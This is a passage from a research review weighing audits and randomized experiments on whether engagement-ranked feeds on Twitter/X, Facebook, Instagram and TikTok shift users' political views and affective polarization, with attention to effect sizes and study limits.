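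The comparison is weaker evidence about extreme content as a whole. The six parties were in Japan, France, Spain and Germany, so it leaves out the United States, where much of the debate about radicalization takes place. Elected politicians may also write more carefully than anonymous accounts with the same views. Because the measure counts people, it would not detect a ranking that showed far-right tweets much more often to the same few people.

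The results for news were less reassuring. Huszár and colleagues examined about 100 million tweets linking to US news articles, and classified the outlets' bias using ratings from two organizations. Under AllSides' ratings, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Under Ad Fontes' ratings, it again amplified neutral outlets less than most others, but it also amplified the partisan left relatively little, by 10.5%. The organizations disagree most about left-leaning outlets; for example, AllSides rates New York Times opinion pieces as left, while Ad Fontes rates them as neutral. Huszár and colleagues also point out that an outlet can consistently favor one party without promoting extreme ideas.

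None of these figures measures a change in users. Twitter could have studied such changes, because it had randomly assigned people to ranked or chronological feeds and kept them there for up to four years. A survey of both groups' political views would have been much more informative about Russell's claim than any count of tweets. It would still have understated the ranking's influence, because people with chronological feeds saw tweets that others had found through ranked feeds.

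Twitter also routinely tested its engagement predictions on the chronological group, but it trained its models only on other users. A difference in accuracy between the two groups therefore wouldn't have shown that the ranking made people more predictable.

### Angry posts and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed for the same people at the same moment. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the researchers recruited 806 American users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

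Participants then rated all the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

| Ratings of tweets | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
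|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
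| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. When the language model GPT-4 labeled the content of the tweets, the results were broadly the same, so the effect doesn't depend only on how participants read them. The ranked feed increased every emotion that Milli and colleagues measured. They had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they thought Twitter would keep whatever made users come back.

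This is stronger evidence that the ranking favors hostility than the earlier correlations between hostile words and shares. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, but the ranked feed was angrier for the same people. The changes in feeling are less informative about polarization, because participants reported them right after reading each tweet and the changes may have faded within minutes. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

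### What the gap between engagement and stated preference implies

According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Yet participants valued the ranked feed's political tweets less. This may be partly because the software counted as engagement some responses that people also give to tweets that annoy them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

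This matters for Russell's claim because many of these users had probably had a ranked feed for years. If the feed had made them want hostile political posts, we would expect them to say they wanted such posts. The ratings fit the simpler explanation that the ranker got engagement from reactions people already had. The ranker's objective would still be bad, since it rewards showing people political posts they would rather not see.

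The ratings don't rule out a change in habits. Russell's theory is about clicks, and a feed could train someone to respond to insults even if she still dislikes them. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they enjoy political fights. Milli and colleagues didn't follow people over time, so they can't show whether participants' habits or tastes had changed since they joined Twitter.

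To test a different objective, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. A "yes" scored 1, indifference 0 and a "no" −1, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, and its readers were happier.

But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A feed that gave people what they asked for could therefore be both calmer and more one-sided. Breaking ties between equally scored tweets in favor of those without hostility avoided much of this problem. The researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from for each person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of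 candidates might find more civil tweets from the other side.

### Which accounts gained in 2023

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to find out which accounts the ranking favored. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They classified an account as left- or right-leaning by which participants followed it.

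Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179, or 90% more. The Associated Press appeared in 52 people's chronological feeds and 12 people's ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts generally gained reach and left-leaning ones lost it, whatever the reader's party. In Democrats' ranked feeds, right-leaning accounts appeared about twice as often as expected from the accounts those Democrats followed.

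Efstratiou and colleagues then looked for other differences between the accounts that could explain these gains. They used a language model to identify tweets that stirred up conflict, which they call agitating. A claim that a politician is trying to destroy America might count, even without an insult. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had also replied to or retweeted 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as one would expect if he had chosen accounts regardless of their politics.

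Their statistical model covered 2,667 accounts and estimated how each characteristic was associated with gains in the ranked feed when the others stayed the same:

- Accounts that posted more agitating tweets gained exposure, while those that posted more political tweets lost it.
- Accounts that Musk had interacted with reached about 1.5 more of the 376 people, on average, than those he hadn't.
- Businesses and government bodies that Twitter had verified under its old system lost exposure. Paying for verification made no detectable difference.
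- Leaning right made no detectable difference, but left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with neutral ones.

Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom they attracted, not because of their politics. That seems plausible for the agitating tweets but less convincing for Musk's attention, since he may have replied to some accounts because he shared their politics. The model also doesn't explain the left's disadvantage. Since nobody randomly assigned accounts to be agitating, some other trait could be responsible. The software that labelled the tweets was imperfect, and the researchers checked it against one person's judgment of 200 tweets.

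The most interesting result for Russell's claim is that conflict was associated with more exposure and politics with less. The ranking seems to have favored accounts that provoked people rather than political content. It also reduced political sorting, as left- and right-leaning participants had more accounts in common in their ranked feeds than in their chronological ones.

Twitter's ranker presumably showed Democrats provocative right-leaning accounts because those accounts got immediate reactions. By contrast, the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation showed left-wing users right-wing articles even though this got fewer clicks.

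### Later audits of X, and TikTok

The rightward lean continued after Twitter became X in July 2023. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected posts that summer from several hundred American users, taking up to 100 from each user's algorithmic feed and up to 100 from their chronological feed. They found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media.

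*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) tested X with 120 automated accounts during the 2024 presidential election. According to Efstratiou and colleagues' summary of the audit, right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts from accounts that the automated accounts did not follow.

Ye and colleagues also compared the feeds of partisan automated accounts with those of politically balanced ones. The favored users gained slightly more in left-leaning feeds (37%) than in right-leaning ones (30%). X mostly showed partisan accounts figures from their own side, and Musk was among those it showed less to left-leaning accounts. This is consistent with the evidence of a rightward lean, because the balanced accounts also had algorithmic feeds, so the comparison wouldn't have detected it if X had promoted conservatives equally to everyone.

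X may not have been the only platform with such a lean. In a 2026 study in Nature, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues used automated accounts on TikTok during the same election and found that its recommendations favored Republican content. They measured the skew by comparing accounts trained on each party's videos, so its size isn't comparable with Huszár and colleagues' percentages. A feed with a partisan skew also isn't necessarily more extreme, since it can favor mainstream Republicans over mainstream Democrats.

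X's lean may have changed again since these audits, because the company published new ranking code in January 2026.

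## What did the 2020 US election experiments on Facebook and Instagram find?

In the autumn of 2020, researchers changed what tens of thousands of Facebook users saw, ran similar tests on Instagram, and paid other users of each platform to stop using it for six weeks. Users' political attitudes barely changed. These experiments test Russell's claim more directly than the audits of YouTube and Twitter do, because they measured effects on users. They make it unlikely that a few weeks of Facebook's ranking made the average American user much more polarized, but they can't show the effects of earlier years of ranking.

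### Who ran the experiments

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the experiments jointly. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. About 14.6 million people saw the invitation to the Facebook feed experiments, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Each of the three Facebook feed experiments ended up with about 23,000 participants.

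The academics who led each paper had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication. The researchers registered their plans before they had the data. Meta covered the costs but didn't pay the academics for the work. However, Meta employees were co-authors and helped write the analysis code, and several of the academics had received grants or fees from Meta or owned its stock.

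### Three changes to the feed

Each feed experiment ran from late September to late December. Participants answered surveys before the changes began and again after the election. The table also includes the experiment in which people left the platforms. The last column gives the effect on affective polarization in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | What people saw | Use | Affective polarization |
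|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | On Facebook, uncivil content almost halved, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds | Time down 21% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram | No significant effect; interval on Facebook about ±0.03 |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Political news fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the feed | Time down 5% | No significant effect; interval about ±0.03 |
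| Fewer posts from like-minded sources (Facebook) | Their share fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | No significant change in time | No significant effect; interval about ±0.03 |
| Six weeks off Facebook | No Facebook feed | Daily use down about 83% | −0.031 (−0.062 to −0.000) |
| Six weeks off Instagram | No Instagram feed | Daily use down about 83% | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |

The chronological feed is the closest test of Russell's argument because it removed engagement ranking altogether. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that the ranked feed led people to spend about 26% more time on Facebook than similar people given the chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed them nearly twice as large a share of uncivil content, which fits the evidence that hostile posts attract engagement. Yet the two groups didn't differ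 significantly in affective polarization, opinions on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

Participants with chronological feeds spent some of the time they saved on other platforms that use recommendation algorithms. Iyer reports that they spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more hours on YouTube over the whole study, or about 1.5 and 4 minutes a day. The experiment therefore compares Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed plus slightly more use of its competitors, not with no engagement ranking at all.

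People often see political news in reshared posts. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) tested a Facebook feed without these posts. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news links. They also knew less about current events, by about 0.07 standard deviations, though it's unclear whether this would hold for Facebook users in general. Their polarization didn't change measurably.

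The third experiment targeted echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common these were. The median US user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side. Political content made up just 6.9% of the median user's feed.

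Nyhan and colleagues moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feed, including posts about holidays and babies. On a typical day, participants in the treatment group saw 92 posts from these sources, compared with 143 in the comparison group. Posts from the other side replaced less than half of the missing posts, and the rest came from sources that leaned neither way. The feed also became slightly more civil. The change had no significant effect on any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, and none of 272 estimates for particular subgroups was significant either.

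People commented on and reshared the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate, an increase of 0.13 standard deviations. This doesn't show whether their taste for such posts changed. If Facebook had been sustaining that taste by showing so many of these posts, it might have weakened when people saw fewer. But the posts that remained after the demotion were presumably those Facebook expected people to like most, so the response rate could have risen even if their taste had weakened.

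The project also tested removing political ads from people's feeds, and according to Stray and colleagues, this had no detectable effect on political attitudes either.

### Leaving the platforms

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of the users on each platform $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks, so that the two payment groups would differ only in how long they stayed away.

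Leaving a platform is a much stronger treatment than a change in ranking, but it can't isolate the ranking's effect. Facebook invited 10.6 million people to this experiment, and the sample includes only those willing to give up their accounts for six weeks in return for payment. People too attached to Facebook to leave it for that long, who may be the ones it affects most, would have declined.

Some people in the deactivation group logged in anyway, so the researchers estimated the effect of staying away completely on people whom the payment persuaded to leave. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram and 8 more on other social apps, which replaced roughly a quarter of the 43 minutes a day they usually spent on Facebook.

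People who left Facebook for a few weeks knew less about recent news, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They also took part less in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Their political opinions changed little, if at all. After the payments ended, they spent 23% less time on Facebook than the comparison group until late December.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that, in these experiments, deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are also small, but larger than those on affective polarization.

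An average effect near zero can also hide opposite changes in different groups. Leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more polarized on issues and strong Republicans less so, although the change among Republicans wasn't statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that both groups may have moved toward Democratic positions. Leaving Facebook also appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump, by the equivalent of about 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this result narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the effect is real, Facebook shifted some votes toward Trump in 2020 without making the two sides dislike each other much more.

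### How segregated was political news?

Sandra González-Bailón led a paper for the same project on who saw which political news. It covered 208 million American Facebook users from September 2020 to January 2021, and about 35,000 websites. Iyer describes its main measure as a segregation index that compares the audiences of the news that conservatives and liberals see.

Suppose the typical news site that conservatives see has an audience that is 67.5% conservative, and the typical site that liberals see has an audience that is 32.5% conservative. The index is then 0.675 − 0.325 = 0.35, about what the researchers found. It would be 0 if both groups saw the same sites and 1 if they had no sites in common.

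Ideological segregation was greater in the news that appeared in people's feeds than in the news they could have seen, and greater still in what they clicked on or shared. Pages and groups contributed more to it than friends did. Many more sites had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* reports that 97% of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false reached more conservatives than liberals.

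The increase between the first two steps suggests that Facebook's ranking added to the sorting that came from people's choice of friends and Pages. But people who follow a partisan Page tend to engage with it, so a ranker that only matched existing tastes would have produced the same pattern. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced one form of this sorting for three months, attitudes stayed about the same.

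### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

An experiment can only rule out effects above a certain size, although press reports often said that the changes had "no effect". Deactivating Facebook changed affective polarization by an estimated −0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to just below zero, so the data are compatible with a reduction as large as about 0.062.

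Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the largest compatible effect is

0.062 / 0.021 ≈ 3 years of growth

and the central estimate is about a year and a half of growth. For five extra weeks off one platform, that isn't obviously small. For an individual it is: if the gap between how warmly people rate the two parties has a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.062 standard deviations is about 1.6 points. But the same average would result if one person in 20 became 31 points less polarized and nobody else changed.

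The interval for Facebook just excludes zero, but Allcott and colleagues don't count the effect as statistically significant. They tested eight main outcomes on each platform, and with that many tests, some can look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell well short of their threshold.

The Instagram estimate is almost the same size, though. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −0.031, with an interval from −0.053 to −0.008. The researchers hadn't planned this calculation, and leaving Facebook isn't the same treatment as leaving Instagram. Dropouts may also have biased the Facebook estimate, since the check for affective polarization on Facebook was the only one of 16 such checks to raise a warning. Still, these results look more like a small effect than none.

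The three feed experiments had similar precision. Cunningham (2023), who evaluated them independently as a fellow of the Integrity Institute, puts the intervals for affective polarization at about ±0.03 standard deviations, equivalent to nearly a year and a half of growth in polarization. Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but that limit is wider because it covers all eight of their measures, including the least precise. Cunningham criticizes the papers for saying that changes "did not reduce" polarization without stating in their abstracts how large a reduction they had ruled out.

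Stray and colleagues later found that alternative rankings on three platforms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. An effect of that size would fall just inside the intervals from the Meta experiments, so the results are consistent.

Cunningham also questions the best-known earlier evidence that Facebook polarizes people, a 2018 experiment in which volunteers stayed off it for four weeks before the midterm elections. Its polarization index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook changes what news people see even if their opinions stay the same. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues report that the 2018 study did find a fall of 0.10 standard deviations in polarization on issues, but their own 2020 results rule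 out a fall as large as 0.04.

### From "switching it off changed little" to "it never changed anyone"

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the 2023 papers added to research showing "little evidence that social media causes harmful… polarization", Inquirer Technology reports. His claim is broader than the experiments can support. Matthew Gentzkow, who led the deactivation study with Hunt Allcott, said the platforms might have contributed to polarization in the past even if using them just before the 2020 election had little impact, according to SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*.

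How much the experiments reveal about the past depends on how quickly Facebook's influence wears off. Suppose that by 2020 Facebook had raised its users' affective polarization by 0.25 standard deviations, about 12 years of growth at the average rate. Five weeks away would then have the following effect:

| Time for half of the influence to fade | Reduction after five weeks | Compatible with the deactivation result? |
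|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.14 | No |
| Three months | 0.06 | Only just |
| One year | 0.02 | Yes |

The deactivation experiment therefore provides good evidence against a large influence that depends on daily exposure, but little evidence about one that lasts for years, such as a change in someone's preferences.

The feed experiments have the same weakness. Cunningham says people had been in them for about six weeks when they answered the surveys. If Facebook's ranking had caused all of the growth in affective polarization, at a steady 0.021 standard deviations a year, removing it for six weeks would have prevented an increase of 0.0024 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3.5 million participants to narrow its confidence interval to ±0.0024.

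#### People with a long history on the platform

Most participants had already used the platforms for years. Even the chronological feed drew on friends, Pages and groups they had added while Facebook was recommending things to them. Turning off a ranking algorithm may also not undo the effects of turning it on. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that researchers who tested X's feed suspect early exposure permanently affects behavior.

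Nyhan and colleagues tested whether changing people's feeds affected newer users more, as it should if Facebook mainly affects people soon after they join. The effects didn't vary with the number of years since joining. But someone who joined in 2017 had been on Facebook for three years by 2020, and the researchers say that only experiments on new users or over longer periods could settle the question.

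For ethical reasons, the researchers also reduced exposure to like-minded posts rather than increasing it, and they warn that the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects. A calmer feed won't necessarily undo any hostility toward the other party that a feed full of angry allies may have caused.

#### A heated election

In the weeks before a presidential election, Americans also hear about politics from television, family, yard signs and text messages, so removing one source may matter less than at a quieter time. Allcott and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their result on issues differed from the 2018 result. But about 20% of their comparison group reported a different vote from the one they had intended in September, so a strong influence could have changed some votes.

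#### Friends and publishers under the old ranking

The experiment on like-minded sources changed the feeds of roughly 11,700 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. If these people were scattered at random, a participant with 500 Facebook friends had about a 2.5% chance of having at least one friend whose feed was also changed. Everyone else kept using the old ranking and talking to participants about what they had seen there.

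Publishers and politicians had no reason to change either. If outrage earns a newspaper more readers on Facebook, it won't write calmer headlines for 11,700 people. A ranking that makes politics angrier in this way affects both groups, so comparing them doesn't measure that effect. Stray and colleagues likewise expect that polarization would fall more if platforms changed the ranking for everyone.

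Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. He considered how much of a person's exposure the experiments changed, how long they lasted, when they took place, and how many of the participants' friends and family they left out. On that guess, a measured effect of 0.03 standard deviations would imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6. Affective polarization would have grown by about 0.34 standard deviations at the average rate since Facebook opened in 2004, so the experiments are compatible with social media having caused all of that growth.

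They are also compatible with social media having caused none of it, and the multiplier is a guess. The wider effects of a change could be the opposite of its effects on individuals. For example, if everyone had a chronological feed, publishers might post far more often to stay near the top.

Cunningham himself doubts that social media accounts for most of the growth in polarization, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarization had been rising for two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most in the groups least likely to use the internet. He estimates that social media supplies only about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, and many other countries with as much social media haven't seen a similar rise. This evidence is less rigorous than a randomized experiment, but it covers decades instead of weeks.

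### Which algorithm did the experiments test?

The results of comparing a chronological feed with an algorithmic one depend on how the algorithm was ranking posts at the time. In a 2024 letter to Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. These emergency changes reduced misinformation in the feeds of the comparison group, which kept the algorithmic feed. Readers of the study by Guess and colleagues might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources better than a chronological feed does.

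The criticism applies most strongly to that finding, which concerns what people saw in the weeks when Facebook was suppressing misinformation, and less directly to the results on polarization. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed milder, the two feeds would have differed less than usual, and the experiment would have understated the effect of the normal ranking. But participants had already had the altered feeds for nearly six weeks when the first survey after the election began on November 4.

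Emergency changes after the election can't explain the deactivation results either, since Meta restored those accounts on November 4. But earlier changes might explain them. Cunningham says Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began. If so, all of them tested a version of Facebook with less partisan content than the one people used in 2016 or 2018. The same problem affects studies of YouTube after 2019.

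The researchers also relied on Meta's software to estimate each person's politics. Other academics can apply to analyze the data through an archive at the University of Michigan, but they can't rerun the experiments with a different ranking or in a different year.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Iyer quotes him as calling the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but also as saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". He was more concerned that Meta had influenced which questions the researchers asked than that it had tampered with the results.

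The experiments' main outcomes covered attitudes, knowledge, participation and use of the platforms, but not whether people had become easier to predict, which is central to Russell's claim. Meta could have tested this by offering both groups the same set of posts to choose from in December.

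## Does changing the ranking on X and other feeds change users' views?

Changing a feed's ranking can change people's views within weeks, though the measured changes are small. In 2023, turning on X's algorithm made users' opinions on policy and current events more conservative, but didn't measurably change how they felt about the two parties. In two later experiments, researchers re-ranked feeds themselves, which slightly shifted people's feelings toward the other party.

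### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments only tested switching an algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching one on. They didn't need X's help, because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one.

In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they were using. They then assigned everyone to one of the two feeds at random, and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and answer a second survey about seven weeks later. The 4,965 people who finished took part in one of two experiments:

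- 1,206 people had started on the chronological feed. About half of them switched to the algorithmic feed, and the rest stayed where they were.
- 3,759 people had started on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. About half of them switched to the chronological feed.

The table compares those who switched with those who stayed, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the larger effects.

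| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| All opinions on policy and news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
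| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. In the raw data, 25% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

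The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is probably real, although one significant result and one insignificant result don't by themselves prove that two effects differ. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the two effects on opinions would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 when calculated from the published figures.

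Participants could switch feeds during the study, but about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension check, 89% were on their assigned feed. Adjusting for people who switched back gave similar estimates. Roughly a fifth of participants dropped out, and those told to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave, but the researchers' checks suggest that this didn't produce the results.

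### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they keep following after they turn it off. Nearly half of the participants let the researchers see whom they followed. Those who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts than those who hadn't (0.17 standard deviations), especially those of conservative activists (0.18). They didn't follow more liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change whom people followed.

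The researchers also used the browser extension to see what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. Switching back would therefore not have restored their earlier feed. The subsample was small, but this result may explain why Meta users' views barely changed when they lost the algorithm.

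The experiment doesn't fully test this explanation, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that people keep following the accounts comes from a different group, who were already using the algorithmic feed before the study began. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, states that the newly followed accounts explain the asymmetry, but the paper claims only that they help explain it.

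The two groups may also have reacted differently because they were different kinds of people. Users have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The difference in reactions remained when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Because the algorithmic feed is the default, many of the people who switched to it had presumably used it before. The experiment may therefore show the effect of returning to X's algorithm, as it was in 2023, rather than of using it for the first time.

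Four outside academics assessed the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All considered it rigorous but had reservations about how far its results apply. Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that X keeps changing its algorithm, and that a study of frequent users can't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. Ramón Salaverría noted that a seven-week study can't show the effects of years of exposure.

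Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the shift in opinion could be a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the algorithm promotes posts that get strong reactions, and in the United States in 2023 these happened to be more conservative. Elsewhere, the same algorithm might favor left-wing posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed did average more likes (13,212) than those in the chronological feed (2,781). Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because they could see which posts X promoted but not why.

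### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithm and changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and had at least some political posts in their feeds. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes. These included animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they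 made up about a tenth of the average feed.

For three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| What the extension did | Moved hostile posts far down the feed | Inserted hostile posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds |
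| Exposure compared with controls | Down 91% | Up 23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

The researchers equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. These emotional effects didn't show up in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed the extension affecting their feed, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

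The two results support each other because they point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts make people colder toward the other party. The sizes of the effects are less certain. The extension demoted a median of 22 posts per user per day in one experiment and inserted only about 5 in the other, yet the effects were nearly the same size. Each inserted post may have had more influence because it took the user's own side. But both confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be quite different in size. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended and don't know how long the change lasted.

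This result is compatible with the study by Gauthier and colleagues, which found no effect on affective polarization. Someone who switches from X's algorithmic feed to the chronological one still sees hostile posts from the accounts she follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts from view. Their experiment shows that these posts can affect people's feelings, but it doesn't show how much X's ranking had added to hostility.

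### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a longer test of the same general idea, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied one of the five, or the platform's ordinary ranking, to each participant's feeds:

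- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable.
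- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of what a person saw.

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group, with an interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.051. The measure combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, which was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

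Stray and colleagues registered this pooled comparison in advance. Pooling makes a small average effect easier to detect, and it tests whether rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average. But it can't identify which feature of the rankings caused any effect, since one of the five only added news and another only reordered existing posts. The results for each ranking are less precise. In the table, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks an effect significant at the 5% level.

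| Ranking | Affective polarization | Time on X | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | +0.19 | −0.38* | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | +0.48* | −0.37* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* | −0.46* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.51* | +0.06 | +0.01 |

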